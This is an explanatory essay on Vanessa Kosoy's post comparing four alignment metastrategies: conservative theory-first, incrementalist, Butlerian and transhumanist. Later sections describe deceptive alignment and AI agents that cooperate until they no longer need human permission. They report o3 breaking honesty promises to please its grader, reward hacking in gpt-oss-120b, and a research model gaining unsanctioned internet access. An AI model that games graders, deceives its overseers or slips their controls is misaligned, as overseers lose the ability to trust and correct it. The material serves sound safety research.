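# Vanessa Kosoy's "AI Alignment Metastrategy": four routes to safe advanced AI compared

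## What does the post compare, and what is a metastrategy?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want. It involves technical questions, such as how a machine could learn human values, and also planning, since a technical answer helps only if it arrives before someone builds a very powerful AI without it. Vanessa Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) is a short post about the planning, on the discussion site LessWrong and its research-oriented sister site, the Alignment Forum. Kosoy compares four routes and favours the first: starting with a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, building AI and aligning it step by step, postponing the most powerful AI indefinitely, and enhancing human intelligence so that smarter people can take over the problem.

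Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), directs AI research at an organisation called ALTER, and is doing a PhD at the Technion in Haifa. In all three roles, Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents from which researchers could prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions. For example, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) study a learner that has to choose well although each of its hypotheses describes the environment only in part. They prove that an efficient algorithm exists for one special case, and call this a small step towards what alignment needs. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an appeal for money to hire a third researcher, listed Kosoy and Alex Appel as the whole team. Kosoy's own research serves the route that Kosoy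 ranks highest, which is relevant when weighing the comparison.

The post grew out of a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) listed reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), built on anything like the current path, would kill everyone. Christiano, an alignment researcher who is more hopeful about work on present-day machine learning, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Kosoy published a review of Christiano's reply on 27 December 2023, arguing against his side mostly on technical grounds: training can produce goals that nobody specified, imitating humans may not scale, and nobody understands how deep learning generalises. The review discussed how the field as a whole should proceed only in places, chiefly in a plea to stop advancing capabilities and think first. Four days later Kosoy judged that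 part "too sloppy" and wrote the post to partly make up for it.

The review also sorted the field into "Prosers", who experiment and iterate, and "Poets", who want to solve problems on paper in advance. It put Yudkowsky among the Poets, but he objected in a comment that paper solutions would not work either, and that humanity should back off and augment its intelligence. The post corrects this weakness by using four categories, one of which is for that view.

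### Strategy and metastrategy

Kosoy defines an alignment strategy as a high-level approach to the technical problem of alignment. The two examples in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* are value learning, in which an AI infers what people value and acts on it, and delegating alignment research to AI. An alignment metastrategy is a high-level approach to reaching a technical solution in a timely and effective way.

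Suppose two groups both believe in value learning. One spends twenty years proving theorems about when a machine can infer a person's goals, and trains nothing powerful until it has proved them. The other tries the idea on each new commercial model and fixes whatever breaks. The groups share a strategy but disagree about metastrategy, which includes the order of the work, what counts as good enough evidence, and what the rest of the world should do in the meantime.

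In a footnote, Kosoy acknowledges that "high-level" is a matter of degree, with a spectrum from a general direction to a fully detailed solution. Kosoy's own proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, is much more specific than "value learning" but still not specific enough for anyone to implement. This only slightly weakens the main distinction, because however detailed a method of aligning an AI is, researchers still have to decide whether to halt other research while they work on it.

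Prosaic alignment is a family of strategies rather than a metastrategy. It means aligning AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods, without first acquiring a fundamental theory of intelligence. Christiano made the case for working on it in 2016. Kosoy calls the metastrategy that usually goes with it "incrementalist", in which researchers advance the capability, align the new system, check the result, and repeat. A researcher could do prosaic work and reject incrementalism, for example by studying existing models while campaigning against training bigger ones. Kosoy's review counted experiments on already known algorithms among the things worth doing during a halt.

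### Transformative AI and the AI defense system

All four plans concern transformative AI (TAI), a term that Kosoy uses in the post without defining it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The test is the effect on the world. A system that enormously accelerated a few important sciences could pass it while lacking many abilities that every human has, which makes the term broader than "AGI" or "superintelligence". Karnofsky also gave a more detailed version, under which any one of three things would do:

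- AI that could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

Aligning one such system would not be enough, because somebody else could still build an unaligned one. In the starkest version of this argument, Yudkowsky says that the chips that run AI are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving, so about two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the big developers all hold back, they only buy time. Building an AI too weak to be dangerous doesn't help either, because it would not stop the next developer. Yudkowsky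 concluded that whoever gets there first must use a powerful, aligned AI for a "pivotal act", which would prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. The stock example is burning every GPU on Earth. Yudkowsky does not advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power the real act would require.

Kosoy accepts that something has to stop unaligned AI, but prefers to call it an "AI defense system". In the review, Kosoy shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", because it carries assumptions and tends to lead to unproductive political arguments. "AI defense system" leaves open what form the protection takes, which seems right to Kosoy because everyone is so uncertain about what is realistic. It also keeps attention on the technical requirement, an aligned AI capable enough to be useful in such a system. Kosoy also disagrees with Yudkowsky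 about design, reading his example as relying on corrigibility, meaning an AI that accepts correction from its operators. Kosoy considers it more promising to have an AI learn human values in full.

The new name no longer suggests a single dramatic deed by a single actor, and it covers milder arrangements. In a footnote, Kosoy distinguishes systems that prevent the creation of unaligned AI from systems that disable it afterwards. But the underlying demand is as large as before, because someone still has to be able to stop everyone else. Asking who would run the system also raises again the political questions that Kosoy wanted to keep out of the technical discussion.

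Each of the four plans has to meet that demand. The conservative plan starts with theory and ends with a defense system. Incrementalists check in every round whether their current AI is good enough to provide one. The Butlerian plan, whose name recalls the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, consists almost entirely of building one without any help from TAI. Only the transhumanist plan has no such step. It instead halts AI work until enhanced people can take over.

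### The four side by side

Kosoy writes three of the plans as procedures. The conservative plan first stops, as far as possible, all work on AI capability outside the process. Researchers then develop the theory of agents until they can propose alignment methods with high confidence. If possible, they leave problems whose solutions would help build powerful AI until last. They then run experiments designed to do as little harm as possible if the theory is wrong. They return to the theory if the results are bad, and otherwise move on to bolder experiments and eventually to the AI defense system.

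The incrementalist procedure starts with an advance in capability, found by any means, including trial and error. Developers then look for a way to align the new design, preferring methods they expect to keep working on stronger systems. They validate the result with tests and with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. If validation fails, they try again to align the same system, whereas conservatives return to their mathematics. When validation succeeds, they deploy a defense system if current capabilities allow it, and then look for the next advance.

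The transhumanist procedure is to stop work on AI, or at least the work that could raise capabilities, then create technology that substantially augments human intelligence and delegate the rest to the augmented humans. Kosoy says only that the Butlerian metastrategy requires a defense system without TAI and that it has few advocates.

| Metastrategy | First move | Who or what solves alignment | What must be stopped meanwhile | Main way to fail |
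|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Halt other capability work and develop a mathematical theory of agents | Human researchers, by theory and then low-risk tests | As much outside capability work as possible | Someone else creates unaligned TAI before the defense system is ready |
| Incrementalist | Find an advance in AI capability | Human developers, one system at a time | Irresponsible use of each new advance until alignment catches up | Capability gets ahead of alignment, through a leak, a misjudged test or a sudden jump |
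| Butlerian | Build an AI defense system without TAI | Nobody, since there is no TAI to align | All development of TAI, indefinitely | The defense system proves too hard to build without TAI |
| Transhumanist | Halt AI work and augment human intelligence | The augmented people | As much AI work as possible, above all on capability | Augmentation takes too long, or changes people's values for the worse |

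Kosoy places most of the metastrategies in the table on a continuum, according to how much they count on stopping irresponsible AI research and for how long, with the Butlerian at the extreme end. The post does not assign the others a position, but their procedures suggest one. Incrementalists need the least, because they only have to control each new advance for as long as one round of alignment takes. The conservative plan calls for a general halt until the defense system works. The transhumanist halt has to last until augmented people exist and have solved the problem, which could take a generation if the augmentation happens before birth.

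"How much" and "for how long" can vary independently, so a total ban for two years and a narrow ban for fifty have no obvious order on the continuum. The continuum also leaves out what people do with the time. The conservative and transhumanist plans could rely on the same halt, one using it for mathematics and the other for biology, and Kosoy suggests that it might make sense to pursue both in parallel.

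### Does the classification hold?

One commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* doubted that the post did more good than harm. They called its scheme "overly simplified" and listed about ten proposals that they thought would not fit it without losing important nuance. Two of these proposals are a fair test of the scheme.

Yoshua Bengio's "AI scientist" is the better known. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) later set the idea out at length. Bengio and his colleagues object to the leading companies' pursuit of generalist agents, AI systems that plan and act on their own across almost all human tasks. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. The plan shares the conservative's caution, but it does not wait for a mathematical theory of agents because it aims to avoid building them. Its methods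 are closer to the incrementalist's, except that an incrementalist accepts capability advances of any kind, while Bengio wants only one kind of system. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, a later LessWrong post, describes the trade-off that predictive systems are less likely to interfere seriously with their own training but are also much less useful. The most likely failure is therefore the familiar one that somebody may build the agents anyway. The plan probably fits best in the table's conservative row, but that placement leaves out the choice of *which kind* of AI to build, because the table records only how much research to stop.

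The other example is the Open Agency Architecture of David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. Human experts and AI systems together write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a formal specification of acceptable outcomes. Machine learning then searches for a plan, and people use it only if a proof shows that it meets the specification within the model. The proposal fits partly in the conservative row, because it requires proof before deployment. It also fits partly in the incrementalist row, because the proof covers one plan in one modelled world, which is much less than a general theory of agents, and because the modelling and searching need strong AI that someone has to develop first. Either placement hides its main idea, that people could get safe work out of a powerful AI by checking its output, without having to trust its motives.

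Kosoy's distinction between strategy and metastrategy is a partial defence, because much of the commenter's list consists of strategies. For instance, "OpenAI's 'AI alignment scientist' agenda" is a case of delegating alignment research to AI, which is one of Kosoy's own two examples of a strategy, so it doesn't need its own row. Kosoy also brings in the other metastrategies for contrast and comparison, and never says that the four exhaust the possibilities. They are still useful reference points in both test cases, since it is easy enough to say what each proposal borrows from which row. It is harder to sort every proposal into exactly one row.

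Another commenter argued that the conservative metastrategy treats two separable choices as one, taking longer and relying on mathematics as the main route. That seems correct. A society could halt the race and spend the time on psychology, or on careful experiments with existing models, but the table has no row for that option.

The critic of the classification also complained that it omits organisational, governance and political strategies, which could to some degree be recombined with the technical ones. The same mathematical programme could be run by a secretive institute, a government laboratory or an international treaty body, and its chances would differ in each. Kosoy does discuss secrecy, government policy and the law on human experimentation, but as obstacles to a plan and hardly ever as options to choose between. In the conservative and transhumanist procedures, nearly all of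 the politics is in the step of stopping everyone else's research "as much as possible", and the table doesn't include a way to do that.

The same commenter ended by saying that Kosoy should have criticised the conservative metastrategy as closely as the other three. The post does treat it more gently, giving one main way it could fail and linking to earlier writing instead of making an argument. Kosoy did not respond to any of these points in the thread. The replies to the comment discuss only the meaning of "h/acc", one of the labels on the commenter's list.

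## Why does Kosoy put mathematical theory first, and can it arrive in time?

The conservative plan in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* has five steps: halt other capability work, develop the theory of agents, test it at low risk, return to the theory if the tests go badly, and otherwise move on to bolder tests until an AI defense system is ready. Within the second step, Kosoy wants results that directly help build stronger AI to come last, if possible. A theorem that leads to a much faster learning algorithm, for example, helps everyone who builds AI, including people who ignore the rest of the theory, and so shortens the time left to finish. Work on how a machine could pick out the person whose values it should serve carries less of this risk, because it does little for a company that wants a more powerful product.

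The tests in the third step should do little harm even if the theory contains an error or its assumptions fail in practice. Suppose researchers have proved that an agent will leave its off switch alone as long as it cannot run code outside its own machine. A careful tester would still keep the agent weak and give it nothing valuable to control, in case it can run code elsewhere.

Kosoy argues that a competent civilisation would clearly follow this order, because it seems to be the only path to a good long-term outcome without unnecessary risks. Kosoy calls this argument only "suggestive" and admits that it doesn't prove the plan is best for people worried about AI in our actual civilisation.

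A competent civilisation could presumably enforce the halt, and would then lose little by being slow. But if people can't stop the AI companies around them, those companies may build advanced AI before a slow, careful plan is finished. One commenter on *AI Alignment Metastrategy* doubted that even a competent civilisation would choose such a plan, because Kosoy assumes a civilisation that is long-termist and roughly utilitarian, and humans tend not to be. This objection seems weaker than the concern about timing, since people don't have to be utilitarians to want to survive. But their values would affect how long they were willing to wait. People who cared mostly about themselves and their children might accept some risk in return for medical advances within their lifetimes.

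### What a theory of agents would supply

Kosoy argues for theory at more length in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the research programme, and in a December 2023 interview with Will Petillo. The main benefit is that researchers could prove, within a mathematical model of an AI and its surroundings, that a design is aligned, or at least state a precise conjecture and gather strong support for it, as cryptographers do. The model might still not match the world. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But the remaining doubt would concern a list of stated assumptions, whereas any step in an informal argument may be wrong or hide an assumption that nobody noticed. Checking the stated assumptions might take physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

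Kosoy also doubts that experiments alone can show how a stronger AI will behave. A trend that researchers have measured may later change suddenly, or developers may switch to a different kind of algorithm. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy compares the study of AI to climate science. Forecasts of warming are uncertain, but physics explains why carbon dioxide heats the planet. Without the physics, people would have only a correlation and could argue endlessly over whether something else caused the warming. Kosoy thinks the study of AI is in that position now. Theorists can make progress without waiting for data because algorithms are mathematical objects. Kosoy also wants experiments, and hopes to set up a group to run them.

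The theory could reach real systems in several ways. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. They might design new algorithms they understand from the start. Or they might only reason by analogy, as people did when they modelled deep Q-learning on Q-learning, a simpler algorithm with a solid mathematical theory. Analogy gives the weakest assurance, but it also requires the least theory to be finished, which matters if time is short.

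### AIXI and its gaps

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how its environment works, gives simpler programs more weight, and adjusts the weights as it makes observations. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI would not be safe, since it would pursue whatever reward somebody gave it, and no computer could run it. But its failings are a guide to what a theory of real agents needs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists five key problems:

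- **Computing limits.** Some of AIXI's hypotheses take forever to run. Kosoy is looking for a "frugal" set of hypotheses, rich enough to describe the real world but structured enough for efficient learning.
- **Guarantees.** AIXI does best on average over a huge range of imaginable worlds, which doesn't ensure that it learns well in the one it inhabits.
- **Values.** AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many others suffer from malaria.
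- **Point of view.** AIXI judges how simple a hypothesis is by how easily it can describe the agent's own inputs and outputs. Physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, which have no observer at the centre.
- **Recognition.** AIXI is a recipe for an ideal agent. A theory also has to identify which real systems are agents, including humans, and what they want.

The problem of guarantees is the easiest to show with numbers. Learning theorists measure a learner's "regret", which is how much less reward it earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than time, because then the average loss per step shrinks towards zero and the learner has in effect learned what it needs.

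Suppose an agent has two actions. One gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other gives 0 forever, and the agent can't know which is which. Kosoy calls an irreversible change like this a "trap". Over 1,000 steps, a wrong first choice loses 1,000 in reward, and choosing by a fair coin loses 500 on average. A biased coin can't guarantee a smaller average loss. If the agent picks action A with probability *p*, its average loss is 1,000 × (1 − *p*) in the world where A is good and 1,000 × *p* in the world where A is bad. These losses add up to 1,000, so for any *p* at least one is 500 or more.

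| Steps | Regret that grows as the square root of time | Average regret from a fair guess at the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 |
| 1,000 | about 32 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

No learning method can therefore guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than time, and more experience doesn't help because the agent gets it only after the irreversible choice. Many theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that there are no traps, but Kosoy points out that the real world has them, such as cliffs to jump off. One proposal is to give the agent some actions it knows are safe, which it explores to discover further safe actions, and so on. Theorists would then compare its performance only with the best policy it could have found this way. However, an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can usually establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

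Even without traps, a very simple world can take a very long time to learn. Suppose a terminal has a password of 20 binary digits and rejects wrong passwords only after the last digit. There are 1,048,576 possible passwords, so an agent needs about half a million attempts on average, even though no mistake is permanent and the whole set-up can be described in a few lines. Kosoy suggests counting the password as randomness and judging the agent only on how fast it learns the part of the world that has structure.

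Infra-Bayesianism, the part of the LTA that people often mistake for the whole, addresses the problem that the world is too complicated for any agent to describe exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case among the possibilities the hypothesis allows, as if playing against an opponent Kosoy calls Murphy.

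### From theory to an aligned AI

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for how an AI could work out what its user wants and pursue it much more effectively than the user can. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find all the computations in that universe that count as agents and look for its user among them. It would discard the hypothesis if it found no user or more than one. Otherwise it would infer the user's utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for that person. It would then choose the policy with the best expected result over all the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function inferred under each one.

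Kosoy imagines starting the AI in a room with one person so that it can identify that person as its user. The person sees everything the AI outputs and the AI watches the person through a camera, so the two affect each other more quickly and directly than the AI and anyone else do. The AI would infer the user's values only from the time before it began to influence the user, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants.

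A common objection is that humans are too inconsistent to have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is "good" or "safe" already assumes that people have more or less definite values. The sun's centre of mass isn't perfectly defined either, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers use it without trouble. This is a fair defence of starting with a simple model, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough when a very powerful AI acts on it. Kosoy accepts that the framework may need extending.

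Kosoy has been more worried that the underlying theory works only for agents whose values obey a rule called the monotonicity principle. In one version of the proposal, the AI would ignore its user's view that some computations are bad. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called this flaw by far the biggest issue with the framework and reported a proposed solution, so far described only in a brief note. The case for theory doesn't depend on this proposal alone, because Kosoy expects the same mathematics to help analyse other methods, such as debate between AIs.

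### How much of the theory exists?

Kosoy wrote in *AI Alignment Metastrategy* that there was "a long way to go" to complete the second step. Under the plan in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, researchers would first need fairly good solutions to all five problems. They would also have to turn Physicalist Superimitation, which was an informal model in 2023, into a rigorous model with unrealistic assumptions, and then into a "semi-realistic" one. Even the semi-realistic model might be usable only in a utopian scenario, such as one in which all capability research stopped and people had 100 years to get the AI running. Researchers would then have to make the assumptions still more realistic, answer questions from other sciences and do the engineering.

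The results so far concern much simpler settings. Kosoy has published a paper on infra-Bayesian "bandits", problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses from the same options and receives a reward each time. Bandits help researchers work out how much data a learner needs, but they contain no traps, because no choice changes what the agent can do next. In their 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak study when a computer can solve such problems efficiently, a question the 2023 overview listed for further research.

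Kosoy's later review also described two papers then in preparation. In one, Appel extended "decision-estimation coefficients" to infra-Bayesian agents. These coefficients are the basis of a nearly universal theory of regret for a standard kind of reinforcement learning. The other, Kosoy's work on "ambiguous online learning", gave preliminary results in the search for frugal hypotheses, but that problem was "still very much open".

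CORAL is very small for an undertaking of this size. In the appeal for a third researcher, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the past year. The money came from the British research agency ARIA, two funds that support work on long-term risks, a donor lottery, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which once concentrated on mathematical work of this kind. The appeal raised nothing. Kosoy believes more people would make a real difference because they could work on the agenda's many separate problems in parallel. Kosoy names the shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck.

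CORAL's priorities partly conflict with the advice to leave capability results until last. In 2023 Kosoy gave the theory of deep learning a low priority, partly because breakthroughs there might help people build stronger AI. But one of the group's main areas is now "compositional learning theory", which Kosoy says may explain why deep learning generalises or lead to competitive new algorithms. The conflict may be hard to avoid, because researchers can't say much about how an efficient agent will behave without understanding how it learns efficiently, and that knowledge is useful to anyone who wants to build one. Kosoy responds to the general worry by arguing that theory usually takes further work to turn into a dangerous system, so leaked theory would do less harm than leaked results from trial-and-error research.

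### Is mathematics the right route?

The commenter who wanted to separate taking longer from relying on mathematics also saw no evidence that mathematics is the right approach, "just loose intuitions and preferences". They thought machine learning, computer science and psychology were more useful for alignment, and these fields use mathematics without relying on provable statements of their problems. Another reader asked whether this shows that alignment can do without rigour, or that those fields are not yet mature enough to have it. The first commenter agreed that the habits of other fields are not evidence either way.

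They also doubted that anyone could "math all the way from atoms to human values" in a form that engineers could implement. Physicalist Superimitation attempts almost exactly that, since it begins with hypotheses about the universe and ends with one person's values. Mathematicians would only have to define how to infer the values, not write them down. But the commenter's doubt applies to the least developed part of the proposal. Kosoy does not know how the definition would work in practice for humans, and hopes to combine it with brain science once the theory is more mature.

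In a footnote, Kosoy responds to people who think such a theory is impossible by saying that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. Since so few people have tried, that is a good reason to fund more theorists, but a weaker reason to make everything else wait for them. An attempt can fail, and the conservative procedure doesn't specify when researchers would conclude that it has, so they could return from the tests to the theory indefinitely. However, Kosoy reported in 2023 that progress had been good for the hours invested, and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole enterprise.

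### The deadline

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy expected "multiple decades" before AI that poses existential risks, and considered forecasts of artificial general intelligence within ten years "a little extreme". By then, MIRI had turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time was left to develop the theory. Kosoy argued that a successful policy would only provide more time, and that developing the theory would still be the most important use of that time.

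Some forecasters expect far less time. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by about the end of 2027. Such an AI would probably have the skills in modelling the world and planning that Kosoy considers dangerous in an unaligned AI. It might still turn out to be safe, so the scenario is not quite the event in Kosoy's estimate.

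Even if the scenario's timeline is several years too early, a group of two or three people could still have too little time to finish the second step. The plan would then depend almost entirely on the halt in the first step. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy supports campaigning for a pause, and wants a detailed mathematical theory, with assumptions supported by experiments and other sciences, before trusting that an AI is aligned. Kosoy hopes CORAL will eventually build a superintelligence based on superimitation, but only if the theory is far more developed, scaled-down models have confirmed its assumptions, and the group can't wait any longer because other projects are about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause.

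AI might also shorten the work, since most of the LTA's open problems are mathematical. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested Kosoy's problems as work for the "armies" of automated alignment researchers. Another liked the agenda but thought theoretical work in the AIXI setting was overrated compared with plans that rely on automating research.

Automated mathematicians would help most where Kosoy has already stated a precise problem. For example, Kosoy conjectured that if an agent behaves ideally, its behaviour almost completely determines its utility function. The conjecture was false as stated. Other versions may be true, and an AI might settle those quickly. Choosing which version matters for humans is harder to delegate, because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definition of "user" or "utility function" captures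 what people mean. Some of the most important claims aren't yet precise enough to prove. One is the informal conjecture that two agents of the kind Kosoy studies will come to agree if they share most of their evidence and start with similar assumptions. Physicalist Superimitation needs something like this to ensure that the AI's beliefs don't lead it to actions its user would consider catastrophic.

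Using existing models for this work seems compatible with the first step, which halts capability research but need not ban the systems people already have. Waiting for better models conflicts with that step, because somebody would have to train them by the methods the plan is meant to stop. Existing models also weaken the advice about the order of the work. If an AI can prove theorems about aligned agents, it can probably look for faster learning algorithms too, and CORAL can't postpone those results when anyone else with a similar model can ask for them.

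## What is wrong with building AI and aligning it step by step?

The incrementalist metastrategy is the closest of Kosoy's four to what AI companies do today. It is a loop of six steps: (1) find an advance in capability, (2) align the new design, (3) check the result, (4) go back to step 2 if the check fails, (5) deploy an AI defense system if current AI is capable enough, and (6) start again.

Kosoy sees three main problems with this plan: keeping new capabilities secret, measuring alignment, and coping with unpredictable progress. For the first two, Kosoy separates what would go wrong even if everyone followed the plan faithfully from what companies do in practice.

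### The case for iterating

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first try with an AI that could overpower them, but he argues that they can learn things beforehand. Researchers can build toy models of alignment failures and study how an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned, before any AI is strong enough for this to be fatal. Developers can also keep training as intelligence gradually rises, so they don't have to carry a method over from a weak AI to a vastly stronger one in one step. Christiano adds that in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to find one, so people could use ideas they would never have had themselves.

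Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but changes the scientific problem much less.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes to address the institutional problem through a "Race to the Top". Under this plan, a company would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods, and use competition for staff and customers to make other companies copy them. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly, an idea that resembles Kosoy's fifth step. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, but he no longer thinks care is enough at the current speed. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*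 (2026), he called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

Under one of his proposals, a company that developed a significantly stronger model could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models for the first 60 to 90 days. This would set a minimum delay between advances, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone had finished aligning the model by then.

### Keeping new capabilities secret

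Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes AI much better at planning, and needs eight months to align the result. If the method leaks after one month, a less careful rival has seven months to build on it. Incrementalists therefore need to keep each advance secret until they have aligned the result, or have a government stop everyone else from exploiting it, or do enough of both. Kosoy thinks this is so hard to arrange, politically and institutionally, that it undermines the plan even in its ideal form.

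Kosoy compares incrementalism to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make pathogens more infectious or deadly to learn how to defend against them. Incrementalists likewise create the hazard they want to study, because they find opaque designs by trial and error and select them only for their capabilities. They could answer that rivals would soon find the same advances, because AI is profitable and deadlier viruses are not. But that answer is weaker for a leading AI company. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over its competitors but also accelerates the field.

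Leaks also harm the conservative plan, but Kosoy argues that the damage is limited. Theory needs further work before anyone can misuse it, and solid theory gives people a better chance of foreseeing the risks of advances based on it. This is a fair point about how much harm the research itself does, but it doesn't make the plan more likely to succeed. Outsiders who build unaligned TAI by trial and error would defeat the plan even if the theorists kept their secrets. AI that writes code has also made it easier to turn a published idea into a working program, so the need for further work offers less protection than it did in 2023.

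In practice, Kosoy wrote, even safety-conscious companies share many technical details. Their employees move to other companies, and non-disclosure agreements are hard to enforce because the employer may never learn of a breach, or may be unable to prove it once the details have changed. Kosoy also doubted that the companies' cybersecurity was very good.

At least one company now practises the kind of secrecy Kosoy said incrementalism needs, which makes outside scrutiny harder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"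 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. However, they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, a question the public has to judge without much of the evidence.

Anthropic decided in autumn 2026 that its next models required better security and alignment than it then had, and delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can modify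 those models without stealing anything. These short leads don't prove that secrets leak, because rivals also do their own research. But a leading company that needed more than a year to align a new system would usually lose its lead before it finished.

In the post, Kosoy considers leaks through people and poor cybersecurity, but the AI can also get past its developer's controls. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

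### How would anyone know that an AI is aligned?

The third step needs a test of alignment. Under one candidate, which Kosoy calls the economic criterion, an AI is aligned if it follows its designer's intent closely enough to be a profitable product. An AI could meet this standard for years and then suddenly fail it, even if its capabilities grew smoothly. Kosoy imagines AI agents that cooperate only because humans could shut them down. People gradually hand the economy over to these agents, until one day the agents no longer depend on human permission. Even if warning signs appeared earlier, the money at stake would make it hard to stop.

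More careful tests face the problem of deceptive alignment, in which an AI works out that appearing aligned will help it achieve some other goal. Developers could also be wrong about an AI that isn't deceiving them, because its good behaviour in the situations they tested may come from reasoning they didn't expect.

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 shows how this can happen. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that pursues its developers' goals behaves exactly like one that pursues a high score, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what o3 believed about its grader. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing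 the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They used training instead of a prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

In one task, the model has promised a supervisor to be honest and has to break the promise to finish its work. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

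| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over users and developers also tended to grow during training. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

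The o3 figures point to a problem with the third and fourth steps of the loop. A reward-seeking model can pass the alignment tests, and if it fails one, training against the failure may only teach it what that grader rewards. Its behaviour could then change wherever it believes nobody is grading it. The figures don't describe a released product, because OpenAI adds safety training before release. They also don't establish deceptive alignment, since a model may value a high score for its own sake and have no further goal to hide.

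The experiment also supports Christiano's position, since the researchers found an alignment failure in an existing system and measured it before it caused a disaster. They first checked their method on models whose goals they already knew.

### Can interpretability tools settle it?

If a model's behaviour can mislead, the alternative is to look inside the model. Kosoy argues that before incrementalists could complete even one round of the loop, they would need tools that can detect *any* unintended motivation. They would also need to know that the tools work, and Kosoy doubts they could without a theory or another reliable measurement to compare the tools with.

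Researchers can partly address this by testing a tool on cases where they know what it should find. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool called the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. They compare it with earlier versions by how reliably it reveals the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a good tool should find "Texas" before the model answers "Austin". For a hidden motive, however, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Researchers can plant a motive in a model and look for it, but success shows only that the tool finds motives like the planted one.

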